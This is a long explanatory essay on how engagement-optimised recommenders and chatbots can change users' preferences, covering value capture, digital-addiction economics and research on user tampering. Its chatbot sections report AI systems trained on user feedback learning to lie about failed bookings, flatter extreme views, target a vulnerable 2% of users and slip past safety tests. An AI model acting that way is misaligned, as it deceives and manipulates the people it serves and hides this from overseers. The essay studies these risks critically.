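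A streak can do damage even if the learner never stops, through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) introduces the idea with a relative's long-planned vacation in Europe. Two friends on the trip refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not met the day's goal. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen extends this to values that are still "in the process of developing". An interest in its early phases fits that description, because the learner hasn't yet worked out what there is to care about.

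The children with certificates lost some of their interest in drawing, and their behavior showed it, but a captured learner may look more devoted than ever. Someone who took up Spanish to talk to a grandmother might now do the easiest lesson at two minutes to midnight to save the streak, and the app would record perfect attendance. Nguyen objects that such people have outsourced a central part of governing themselves, the continuing work of deciding what they value in light of their own experience. They take their values "off the rack" instead. One might reply that a crude target helps many people do what they already wanted to do, and that a walker who treats the step count as a rough guide hasn't been captured. The difference depends on whether the learner would drop the streak if it got in the way of learning Spanish.

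### How much use people would rather do without

Economists have tried to measure how much social media use exceeds what people would choose for themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation here means only that using something today raises demand for it tomorrow, with or without a cue, so a growing interest would qualify. People have a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

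The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020, and analyzed the 1,933 who stayed to the end. An app called Phone Dashboard logged time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day before the experiment. The researchers randomized two treatments independently. A quarter of participants got a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Sixty percent could set their own daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day.

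Paying people to use the apps less cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. This persistence is the evidence for habit formation. Letting people set limits on their own use cut it by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% still had ones strict enough to matter at the end, and on average people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for a restriction on themselves suggests that they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

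Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps in the long run without self-control problems. In the model, removing temptation immediately cuts use by about 24 minutes a day. Using the apps less now also weakens the pull to use them later. They estimate that each minute a day cut for three weeks reduces use by another 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 0.10 over the three after that. If the lower use continues, these effects accumulate and roughly double the total reduction, to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

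The 31% depends on the model, which predicted that the effect of the limits would grow over time, but it shrank slightly. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, adds that short-form video has grown dramatically since then. It also reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

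These results are compatible with Anderson's figure of under 2.5%, because a clinical scale requires a cluster of symptoms, while the economists' definition covers anyone who uses their phone more than they intended. In the economists' own survey, 41% of people often or always had at least one symptom of more severe addiction. The 31% also doesn't measure use without interest. Someone absorbed in a lecture on black holes may stay up later than planned, and someone who scrolls purely out of habit may have no wish to cut down. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what people were looking at, so it could not distinguish the lecture from the scrolling.

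### The same log from two different users

Economists have a framework for how past use makes people want more, and it covers both good music and heroin. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that listening to music builds up "consumption capital", the skill and experience that let a person get more out of later listening. They wanted to explain changes in behavior without assuming changes in taste, so they would say that someone who grows to love jazz has become better at enjoying it rather than acquired a new taste for it. In their account of heroin, use reduces this capital, so the user needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria.

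Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put both cases into one model. Past consumption builds a stock, S, and a larger stock makes a little more consumption now more attractive. Something is addictive for a person if consuming more today leads them to consume more later, and the examples include jogging and religion as well as cigarettes. An addiction is beneficial if the stock itself improves the person's life or earnings, and harmful if it makes them worse. (Samsun Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, has since applied the idea to recommenders.)

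Becker and Murphy's title refers to people who plan ahead, allowing for how today's use will affect them later. The phone experiment gives little support for such foresight. Participants learned of the bonus three weeks before it started, and a planner would have begun cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. They cut down by only 12% of the amount the model implies for full foresight, even though they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects. Becker and Murphy note that completely short-sighted people can become addicted too, so the stock is still useful without the foresight.

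Consider a short-sighted user who chooses an amount of use, c, to get the most enjoyment out of the present period:

enjoyment = c(1 + S) − c²/2 + bS

next period's S = 0.5S + 0.4c

The first two terms represent what the user gets from the session itself. A larger stock makes each unit of use more enjoyable, while −c²/2 represents the user growing tired of the session. The last term, bS, represents the stock's effect on the rest of the user's life. This might be a benefit (b > 0), such as the pleasure of hearing more in any music that is playing, or a harm (b < 0), such as poor sleep and a wandering mind.

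When the user decides how much to watch, past use has already fixed S, so bS is the same whatever the user does now. Enjoyment is highest where one more bit of use adds nothing, which is where 1 + S − c = 0, or c = 1 + S. The value of b drops out. Starting from S = 0, the first four periods look like this:

| Period | Stock S | Use c | Enjoyment if b = +4 | Enjoyment if b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
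| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.58 | −0.62 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 4.59 | −1.49 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 2.08 | 6.51 | −2.16 |

Use climbs along the same path in both cases and eventually levels off at 5. Because the usage logs are identical, a reader cannot tell from them alone which user's life is getting steadily better and which user's has become worse than if they had never started.

Adding session ratings or responses to price to the log doesn't distinguish the two users either. If the app asks them to rate each session, both give the same rising scores, because the session terms don't contain b. Stigler and Becker suggested looking at how strongly people respond to price, because they thought demand for beneficial addictions is more sensitive to it. But if each unit of use costs p, measured in the same units as enjoyment, both users choose c = 1 + S − p and cut back equally.

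Ratings of the whole day, including the hours away from the app, would distinguish the two users because they would include bS. A long enough break would also distinguish them. Suppose both users stop in period 4. Each loses 2.17 units of enjoyment in that period compared with carrying on, so we can't infer b from how much they miss the app on the first day. By the next period, the user with b = −4 is at −2.17, better than the −2.68 that continued use would have brought, and keeps recovering as the stock wears off. The user with b = +4 is at 2.17 instead of 8.32, and the remaining enjoyment is fading.

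It would also help to find out what the stock consists of. In the model it is only a number, but in a real person it might be knowledge of jazz, a cue-driven habit or a sensitized craving, each measured differently. Another possible test is to see how people respond to information, since those who learn that b is negative may cut down if they are able to. Becker and Murphy point out that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964.

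Allcott and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with real data. Their model has a term just like bS, and they could not separate it from how much people liked the apps to begin with by measuring use alone, so they declined to fully assess whether social media leaves people better or worse off. They wrote that people might find more peace of mind after a longer period of reduced use, or might miss their friends and family.

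## Why a system rewarded for engagement can gain by changing its users

In Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes present use more attractive, whether or not it benefits the user. The model takes the product as given, but a recommender chooses what to show next and so influences which tastes develop. Some tastes lead to more engagement than others, so a system whose reward depends on later engagement can gain by moving users towards those tastes.

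### How the change pays off

Suppose a feed shows Finley one clip at a time and gets a reward of 1 whenever Finley watches to the end. A comedy clip has a 50% chance, whatever came before it. The first jazz clip has only a 30% chance, but each jazz clip raises the chance for the next one by ten percentage points, up to 90%. The better choice then depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Expected reward from comedy every time | Expected reward from jazz every time |
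|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

With a horizon of ten, jazz earns more total reward than comedy. The first two jazz clips do worse than comedy would have done, but they make Finley like jazz more, which raises the reward from later clips.

The system can learn to show jazz early without a model of how Finley's tastes work. During training, it tries different clips, partly at random, and some users happen to get a run of jazz early on. Their total engagement is higher, so the training update makes early jazz more likely. The engineers who chose the reward and the time horizon didn't have to think about changing anyone's taste. The calculation would be the same if the clips were about a conspiracy theory, or if the chance of watching rose because Finley could no longer put the phone down.

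*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons why some preferences lead to more engagement than others. More content may suit them, and strong preferences can produce more engagement than weak ones. People with certain tastes may also be easier to predict. The paper simulates this last possibility, with users of some tastes choosing less randomly than others. A recommender with a long horizon got an average of 7.49 units of engagement per user, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only at the next choice. But measured by the preferences users started with, the same choices scored −0.08 for the long-horizon recommender and 1.99 for the short-horizon one. The long-horizon recommender's users were more engaged, but with things they would originally have considered worthless.

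The researchers were testing penalties on preference shift, so they deliberately set up a world in which a long-horizon recommender would do this. The result shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it occurs.

### An incentive, a behavior and an effect

A system that would gain by changing its users does not necessarily change them. It has an incentive to change them if doing so would raise its reward. It has learned to do so if training has produced a policy that acts on that incentive. Showing that it has affected people requires a further step, which is to show that real users ended up with different preferences from those they would otherwise have had.

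A system can have an incentive to change its users' tastes without succeeding. It may have too little data to learn how, or it may learn a strategy that doesn't work on real people. Users' tastes can also shift under a system that gains nothing from the shift. In the simulation, the short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

An incentive to change people isn't sinister in itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that learns in what order to set math exercises. Its purpose is to change students, so it would be useless if it didn't respond to that incentive.

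### Changing the audience without looking ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a short horizon can fail as a safeguard, even though a system that counts only the next click seems to have no reason to invest in changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause it by changing who its users are, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what a given reader wants to click. Either change could make clicks easier to predict, which would improve the recommender's score without making it any better at its job. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and the predicted crashes don't happen.

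Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" when enough training would lead the learner to act on it. To see what reveals one, they had a program play a game against its own previous move, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always defects gets −½ in every round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like showing Finley the first jazz clip, which lowers today's result but improves tomorrow's. The researchers wanted the program to defect, because the objective they had given it was to maximize only the present round's score.

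With ordinary training, the learner defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but large populations with frequent copying often ended up cooperating. A learner that has been cooperating for a while benefits from its own earlier moves and scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −½, so the selection step copies the cooperator.

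Something similar can happen without any selection. Q-learning is a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Even when set to consider only the present round's reward, it settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. When a program that tends to repeat itself cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating seems to bring more reward than it does. But this result required specially chosen starting conditions, and without them the program always learned to defect.

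They also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would pick, and its predictions decided which article went on top. The simulation always made readers more interested in whatever the site put on top, so the experiment tested whether selecting the most accurate networks would add to this change. When the researchers repeatedly copied the most accurate of 20 networks, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. This happened only once the networks were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak recommenders couldn't take advantage of their effect on readers. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

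A company that retrains its models, compares versions and ships the most engaging one is running a similar loop. Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue that retraining and tuning could push recommenders towards strategies that raise engagement in the long run, even if each model learns only from short-term signals. The week-long tests that Nie and colleagues used to choose between versions of their social chatbot could have this effect, because if a version's conversations on Monday made users keener to chat, their extra chatting on Friday would have counted in its favour.

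The team also found that training on conversations with the latest model raised depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older ones. A mundane explanation is that recent conversations reveal the current model's weaknesses. The selection was also much weaker than in Krueger's experiments. Meta released eight models in about nine months, and ordinary differences in quality between them could easily have outweighed any gain from changing users.

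Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments mostly benefited another. Rotation nearly eliminated cooperation in the game in most conditions, but it didn't help on the news site. They point out that removing a system's reason to change people is different from giving it a reason to keep them the same. They usually prefer removing the reason, because people should still be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

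### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal influence diagram to locate the incentive. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and circles are the other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects.

The simplest diagram of a recommender contains its recommendations, its record of the user's behavior and its reward, but not the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate why preferences matter with an example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for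 the preferences the recommender can't see. Since what people read can change their interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later preferences.

There are now two kinds of route from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded response → reward

recommendation → later preferences → later recorded response → later reward

The designers want the system to earn reward by showing people things they like. But if the system can also affect people's preferences, and some change in those preferences would raise its expected reward, then changing them is what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal, something worth bringing about for the sake of reward.

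They use this idea to define two terms. User tampering is "learnable" for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some point. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but doesn't guarantee it. The first definition describes an incentive and the second a learned behavior.

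Neither definition requires harm, and the second covers more than the word "tampering" suggests. If people tire of a song when they hear it every day, a music service may learn to space out their favorites. If listening didn't affect taste, the same training would have produced a service that played them constantly. The service therefore exploits user tampering by this definition, although most listeners would welcome the result. A feed that turned Finley into a knowledgeable jazz lover because jazz lovers watch more would count too. The definition identifies systems whose choices depend on how people change, whether or not those changes are objectionable.

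Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as "transition tampering", because the recommender changes how likely the user is to click. In technical terms, this likelihood is part of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. They distinguish this from reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that turns outcomes into points, like a student who breaks into the school's computer and changes how it marks the exam. The user's response decides whether the recommender gets any reward, but a click is worth one point both before and after the tampering.

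The distinction matters in practice because several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with does not affect what the system observes next. A person's preferences do affect it, through clicks, and a recommender that ignored clicks would have nothing to learn from. Another proposed fix could carry over in principle: model the user's preferences at the outset, then reward the system for the engagement that model predicts, whatever the user actually does. But if the user later took up politics independently of the system, it would keep making recommendations based on the user's old preferences.

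### Polarizing simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would act on the incentive. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. It sees only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user has clicked. There are five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

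| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever left-wing users get a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages above 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users, and nothing polarizes centrists.

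A system can get more clicks by exploiting this effect. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get an expected 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the system shows seven right-wing articles first, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, should then get about 17.3 clicks, for a total of about 18.

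The researchers trained a Q-learning recommender that valued later clicks almost as highly as immediate ones, and ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, though they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often. It did the opposite with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it mostly recommended what they had liked from the start. The same three phases appeared with four types of user not included in its training.

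An obvious objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into their simulation. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, but they concede that their version is greatly simplified. The simulation also favors the recommender in a way they don't discuss, because the simulated users never leave. A real reader who got a week of irritating articles might close the app before the recommender gained any engagement from polarizing them.

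The simulation doesn't show whether real feeds polarize people. It does show that if there is a way to change users' preferences, a standard algorithm can find it from click counts alone, learn which users it works on, and use it even when that means several poor results in a row first. The algorithm started with no information that users had preferences or that those preferences could change. However, the researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions that companies would use have no such guarantee, and might fail to find this strategy or settle on another.

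Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It received about as much reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. The comparison is flawed, though, because random choices include some opposing articles, so the crude recommender also accidentally polarized its users a little and benefited from it.

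### Chatbots that learned to please the gullible

A chatbot can affect people more directly than a feed because it writes its own material. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the current version, then trained it towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated.

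They chose four settings where they expected trouble:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To say the booking went through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
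| Political questions | The user has strong views and likes agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, but most of them exploit what the user is already like. Someone who wants encouragement to take drugs and gets it has been badly served, but already had that preference. Action advice comes closest to the mechanism in the jazz example. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful act had a good experience and then rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, so a nudge in the first exchange raised the reward in the next. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that a horizon of two exchanges can be enough for this effect. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly.

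It would be unrealistic for every user in the therapy setting to reward bad advice, so the researchers made only a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest gave sensible ratings. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their bad ideas, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions presented gameable users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

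Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely improved the therapy chatbot's behavior, although it raised scores on safety tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot went from lying outright to steering people away from booking at all, which was harder to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the problem, and they missed it entirely when only 2% of users were gameable.

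The researchers also let some of the trained models write out their reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these justifications don't establish that the models had a plan.

No real users took part, and the results depend on language models' predictions of how people would rate a conversation. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people would have to give feedback like this. That is plausible, but real feedback is much scarcer and noisier than the simulated feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot rarely leave a heart, for example, so finding a vulnerable 2% would probably take far more data.

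### Newer models and real people

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a related experiment on two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audiences picked the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the models on the winners.

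Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, for example, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% with one of the training methods. Some increases were small in absolute terms, such as the rise in misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches from 2.3% to at most 2.6%.

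El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Skill at pleasing a simulated audience therefore carried over, at least slightly, to a human one. But each audience made only one choice, so the models could not gain by changing anyone.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used real users. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the training signal partly because they were correlated with continued use. People who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, though this doesn't show that hearts caused them to stay. After training, the chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model used to predict hearts also sometimes gave proper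 refusals lower scores, which is roughly the pressure Williams and colleagues simulated. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn from real people's reactions how to get more of them, but not that anyone came to want something new.

Other experiments show that AI systems can influence people when instructed to, but don't test whether the systems learn to do so. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes work by Sabour and colleagues, who instructed GPT-4o advisers to pursue a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful. This is good evidence that a chatbot can steer people's choices without their noticing. But choosing an inferior option once doesn't show that someone has come to prefer it.

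How often a model tries to manipulate people also doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. The finding comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which measured the two separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A milder chatbot might therefore change its users' preferences when one full of manipulative phrases doesn't.

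### Do deployed systems do this?

One reason to doubt that commercial systems tamper with preferences is their short horizons. X's published ranking model scores only immediate actions, and Meta's social chatbot was trained on one reply at a time. Neither calculation includes what the user will be like next month, so neither directly rewards the system for changing users.

This is a good reply to the claim that every feed is already running a long campaign to change its users, but it is weaker as general reassurance. Selection among versions can favor models that change people, as in Krueger's experiments, although the pressure may not be strong. A lot can also go wrong without a long horizon, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait by hand, which suggests that their rankers had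 learned to favor both. These are learned behaviors in real products, but they exploit tendencies people already have, and the systems needn't have gained from any lasting change in users.

Companies are also moving toward rewarding longer-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and others were considering training on long-term measures, originally in part to get rid of clickbait. Such training discourages clickbait, but it also makes it possible for a system to gain later from having changed its users. Pinterest has since tested a long-term method on its home feed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on what users do after a recommendation. One of the measures Pinterest used to judge the results, "successful sessions", correlates with how many days people were active in the past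 two weeks. A rise in either measure could come from a feed that has become more useful or from one that has changed what people want.

There is therefore a strong case that a system has an incentive to change its users' tastes when those tastes can change and its rewards or model selection depend on engagement far enough in the future. Simulated systems have learned to act on this incentive, and systems trained on real people have learned to get clicks and hearts in ways their makers didn't want. But none of the experiments with real people has traced the whole process in a commercial system, from its reward to a lasting change in what users want to the extra engagement that results.

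Filling the gap would be hard even for a willing company, because to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, it would have to know what its training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A programmer can find this out in a simulation by deleting the line of code that makes users change, but a company would have to estimate the effect of its recommendations from the behavior of people who were changing anyway. Outsiders have less information, since most platforms keep their recommenders private. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, even Twitter, which had published some of its code, had not released the model weights an audit would need.

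## When a change in what someone wants is legitimate

A system that gains by changing its users may still change them for the better, as the music service does when it learns to space out people's favorite songs. So we can't tell from the incentive alone whether a change is objectionable. Ammann argues that this depends on how the change comes about. She makes this argument in her essays and summarizes it in a workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

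### Ammann's argument

Ammann starts from the premise that people's values change. Anna replaces a value when she decides that animals matter morally and gives up meat. Bob adds one when he comes to value compassion as well as courage. Clara refines one when she starts to think that honesty rules out not only lying but also misleading people with true statements.

Ammann argues that these people did more than discover values they already held, because their values could have developed differently. The same childhood hatred of violence could lead someone to pacifism or to the view that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. People also keep running into things they have never had an attitude towards. Reliable contraception, for instance, raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women.

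Ammann's next premise is that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures rather than the merits of its decisions. She doesn't judge a change by its result, because the change also alters the standard of judgment. Daniel would have called a month of concerts a waste of time before he learned to like jazz and time well spent afterwards, so he isn't a neutral judge at either point. Legitimacy may come in degrees, and Ammann leaves open whether every change is either legitimate or illegitimate.

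The last premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, because they influence what people see and can bias the conclusions people draw from it. They can therefore do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

Preventing a change can also wrong someone, though this is less obvious. Ammann points out that we would call a society authoritarian if it stopped people from exploring new values, even if it left their current ones alone. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she also argues that people have often been wrong about what is worth caring about, so they should act on their best current view while leaving room to revise it. A company whose staff read job applications may realize halfway through that it wants something its criteria don't mention. If a program applies the criteria instead, however accurately, nobody is reading the applications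 to notice this.

Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how much the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change is clearly legitimate by this standard, because he chose to go to the concerts and could have quit in any week. Elsa may have gone to her first cult meeting freely, but the cult then weakened the abilities she would have needed to leave.

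Finley, who learned to love jazz from a feed, didn't direct the first few weeks, and we don't know whether Finley could have stopped. If Finley had noticed in week three that the feed was all jazz and tapped "not interested", the clips might have gone away. Or they might have been back the next day, with Finley watching them at two in the morning. The change is much easier to defend in the first case.

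It also matters when we check whether someone is free to stop. By the end, neither Finley nor Elsa wants to stop, so learning that they could tells us little. The ability to change course is most valuable while the person still has doubts.

### Pursuing a value before one has it

Daniel's behavior is puzzling in its own right. He wouldn't need to learn to love jazz if he already valued it, and if he doesn't value it, it's unclear what reason he has to sit through music that bores him.

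In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes two ways people change themselves. She calls one of them self-cultivation and gives an example from a visit to relatives in Hungary. She was a vegetarian at the time and kept refusing the meat dishes they had cooked. She decided that being a good guest meant eating the food, and then that it meant enjoying it. Because she already valued hospitality, she could see in advance what she would gain.

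She had no such view when she began a doctorate in classics. She could see something good in a classicist's life, but could not have said much about what it was. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She did all this to come to see the value of the texts. Callard calls this aspiration.

On her account, valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. She believes that opera is valuable, but it was her mother who valued it enough to spend a great deal of money to hear it at Bayreuth. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, she says that people who value something also respond to it emotionally, treat it as a reason to act, and feel that these responses are warranted. An aspirant is trying to come to value something in this full sense.

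In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard uses "proleptic" for the reasons aspirants act on, which rest on a value they know they can't yet fully appreciate. Her later book, *Aspiration*, compares two students in a music class, an example Katsafanas retells in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). One student only wants a good grade. The other wants a good grade too, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that didn't help her appreciate music. She listens partly for the grade or the chocolate, which appeals to the person she is now, and partly for the value of music as the person she is trying to become would see it.

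Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain this. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his head. As he kept at it, running got easier, he noticed more things to enjoy, and he came to love it for its own sake. He always had ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more of them over time. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, not a desire for it.

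For judging feeds, it doesn't matter much who is right about the theory of reasons. Callard and Katsafanas agree that people can rationally work their way into a new value. The running example also shows that someone can start an activity for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Whether Finley can become an aspirant later

Callard follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in saying that people change themselves if they act on what they take to be reasons for the change. A woman whose friends cut her hair while she sleeps hasn't changed herself, and neither has a woman who slowly loses her accent while living abroad. Finley's first weeks with the jazz videos seem similar to the lost accent.

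But Callard's account does not require the first glimpse of a value to come from within. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes her book as calling aspirants "characteristically needy people", who depend on parents, teachers and coaches because they can see that their own ideas of value fall short. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* explains that Callard also sees the moment of decision as part of a longer journey, so Finley does not have to qualify at any single instant.

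The four-phase model, in which learners gradually come to sustain an interest that outside triggers started, suggests how this could happen. Suppose a clip mentions that the saxophonist is quoting another tune. Finley can't hear it, suspects there is more to the music than has been apparent so far, and looks for the original recording. From then on Finley is aspiring, even though a recommender picked the clip. This is an inference from two separate bodies of work, because the psychologists measured interest but not people's reasons for pursuing it.

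Becoming an aspirant later doesn't excuse how the interest began. After being drugged, Elsa might also study jazz with great devotion and refuse every shortcut. One difference is that Daniel was first drawn in by his friend's enthusiasm and the music itself, and Finley by at least the music. Elsa's attraction didn't depend on anything about jazz, since the cult could have used the same drugs and pressure to make her love polka.

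### Preferences about being changed

A more direct approach is to ask people how they want to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from the fact that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers can't stand mushrooms but wishes they liked them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them.

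The best case for this test is a recommender that shows a researcher mushroom recipes until they come to like mushrooms. The system would have changed a preference, and the researcher would be pleased. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't separate this from an unwelcome change, since the system causes both. They add that it would also be bad for a system to keep people stuck with preferences they want to lose.

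People care about how their preferences change as well as what they end up wanting. The researcher might welcome recipes but not subliminal images of mushrooms. Franklin and colleagues call these preferences about change "preference-change preferences." They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious influence because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

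Finley, who had no wishes about jazz, is a counterexample. People also have wishes that a decent system should refuse. For example, a man might ask his feed to help him despise his neighbors. Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical.

### The four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features:

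- **Incentive:** influencing the person would raise the system's reward.
- **Intent:** the system acts through something like reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves its objective. One definition, modeled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it.
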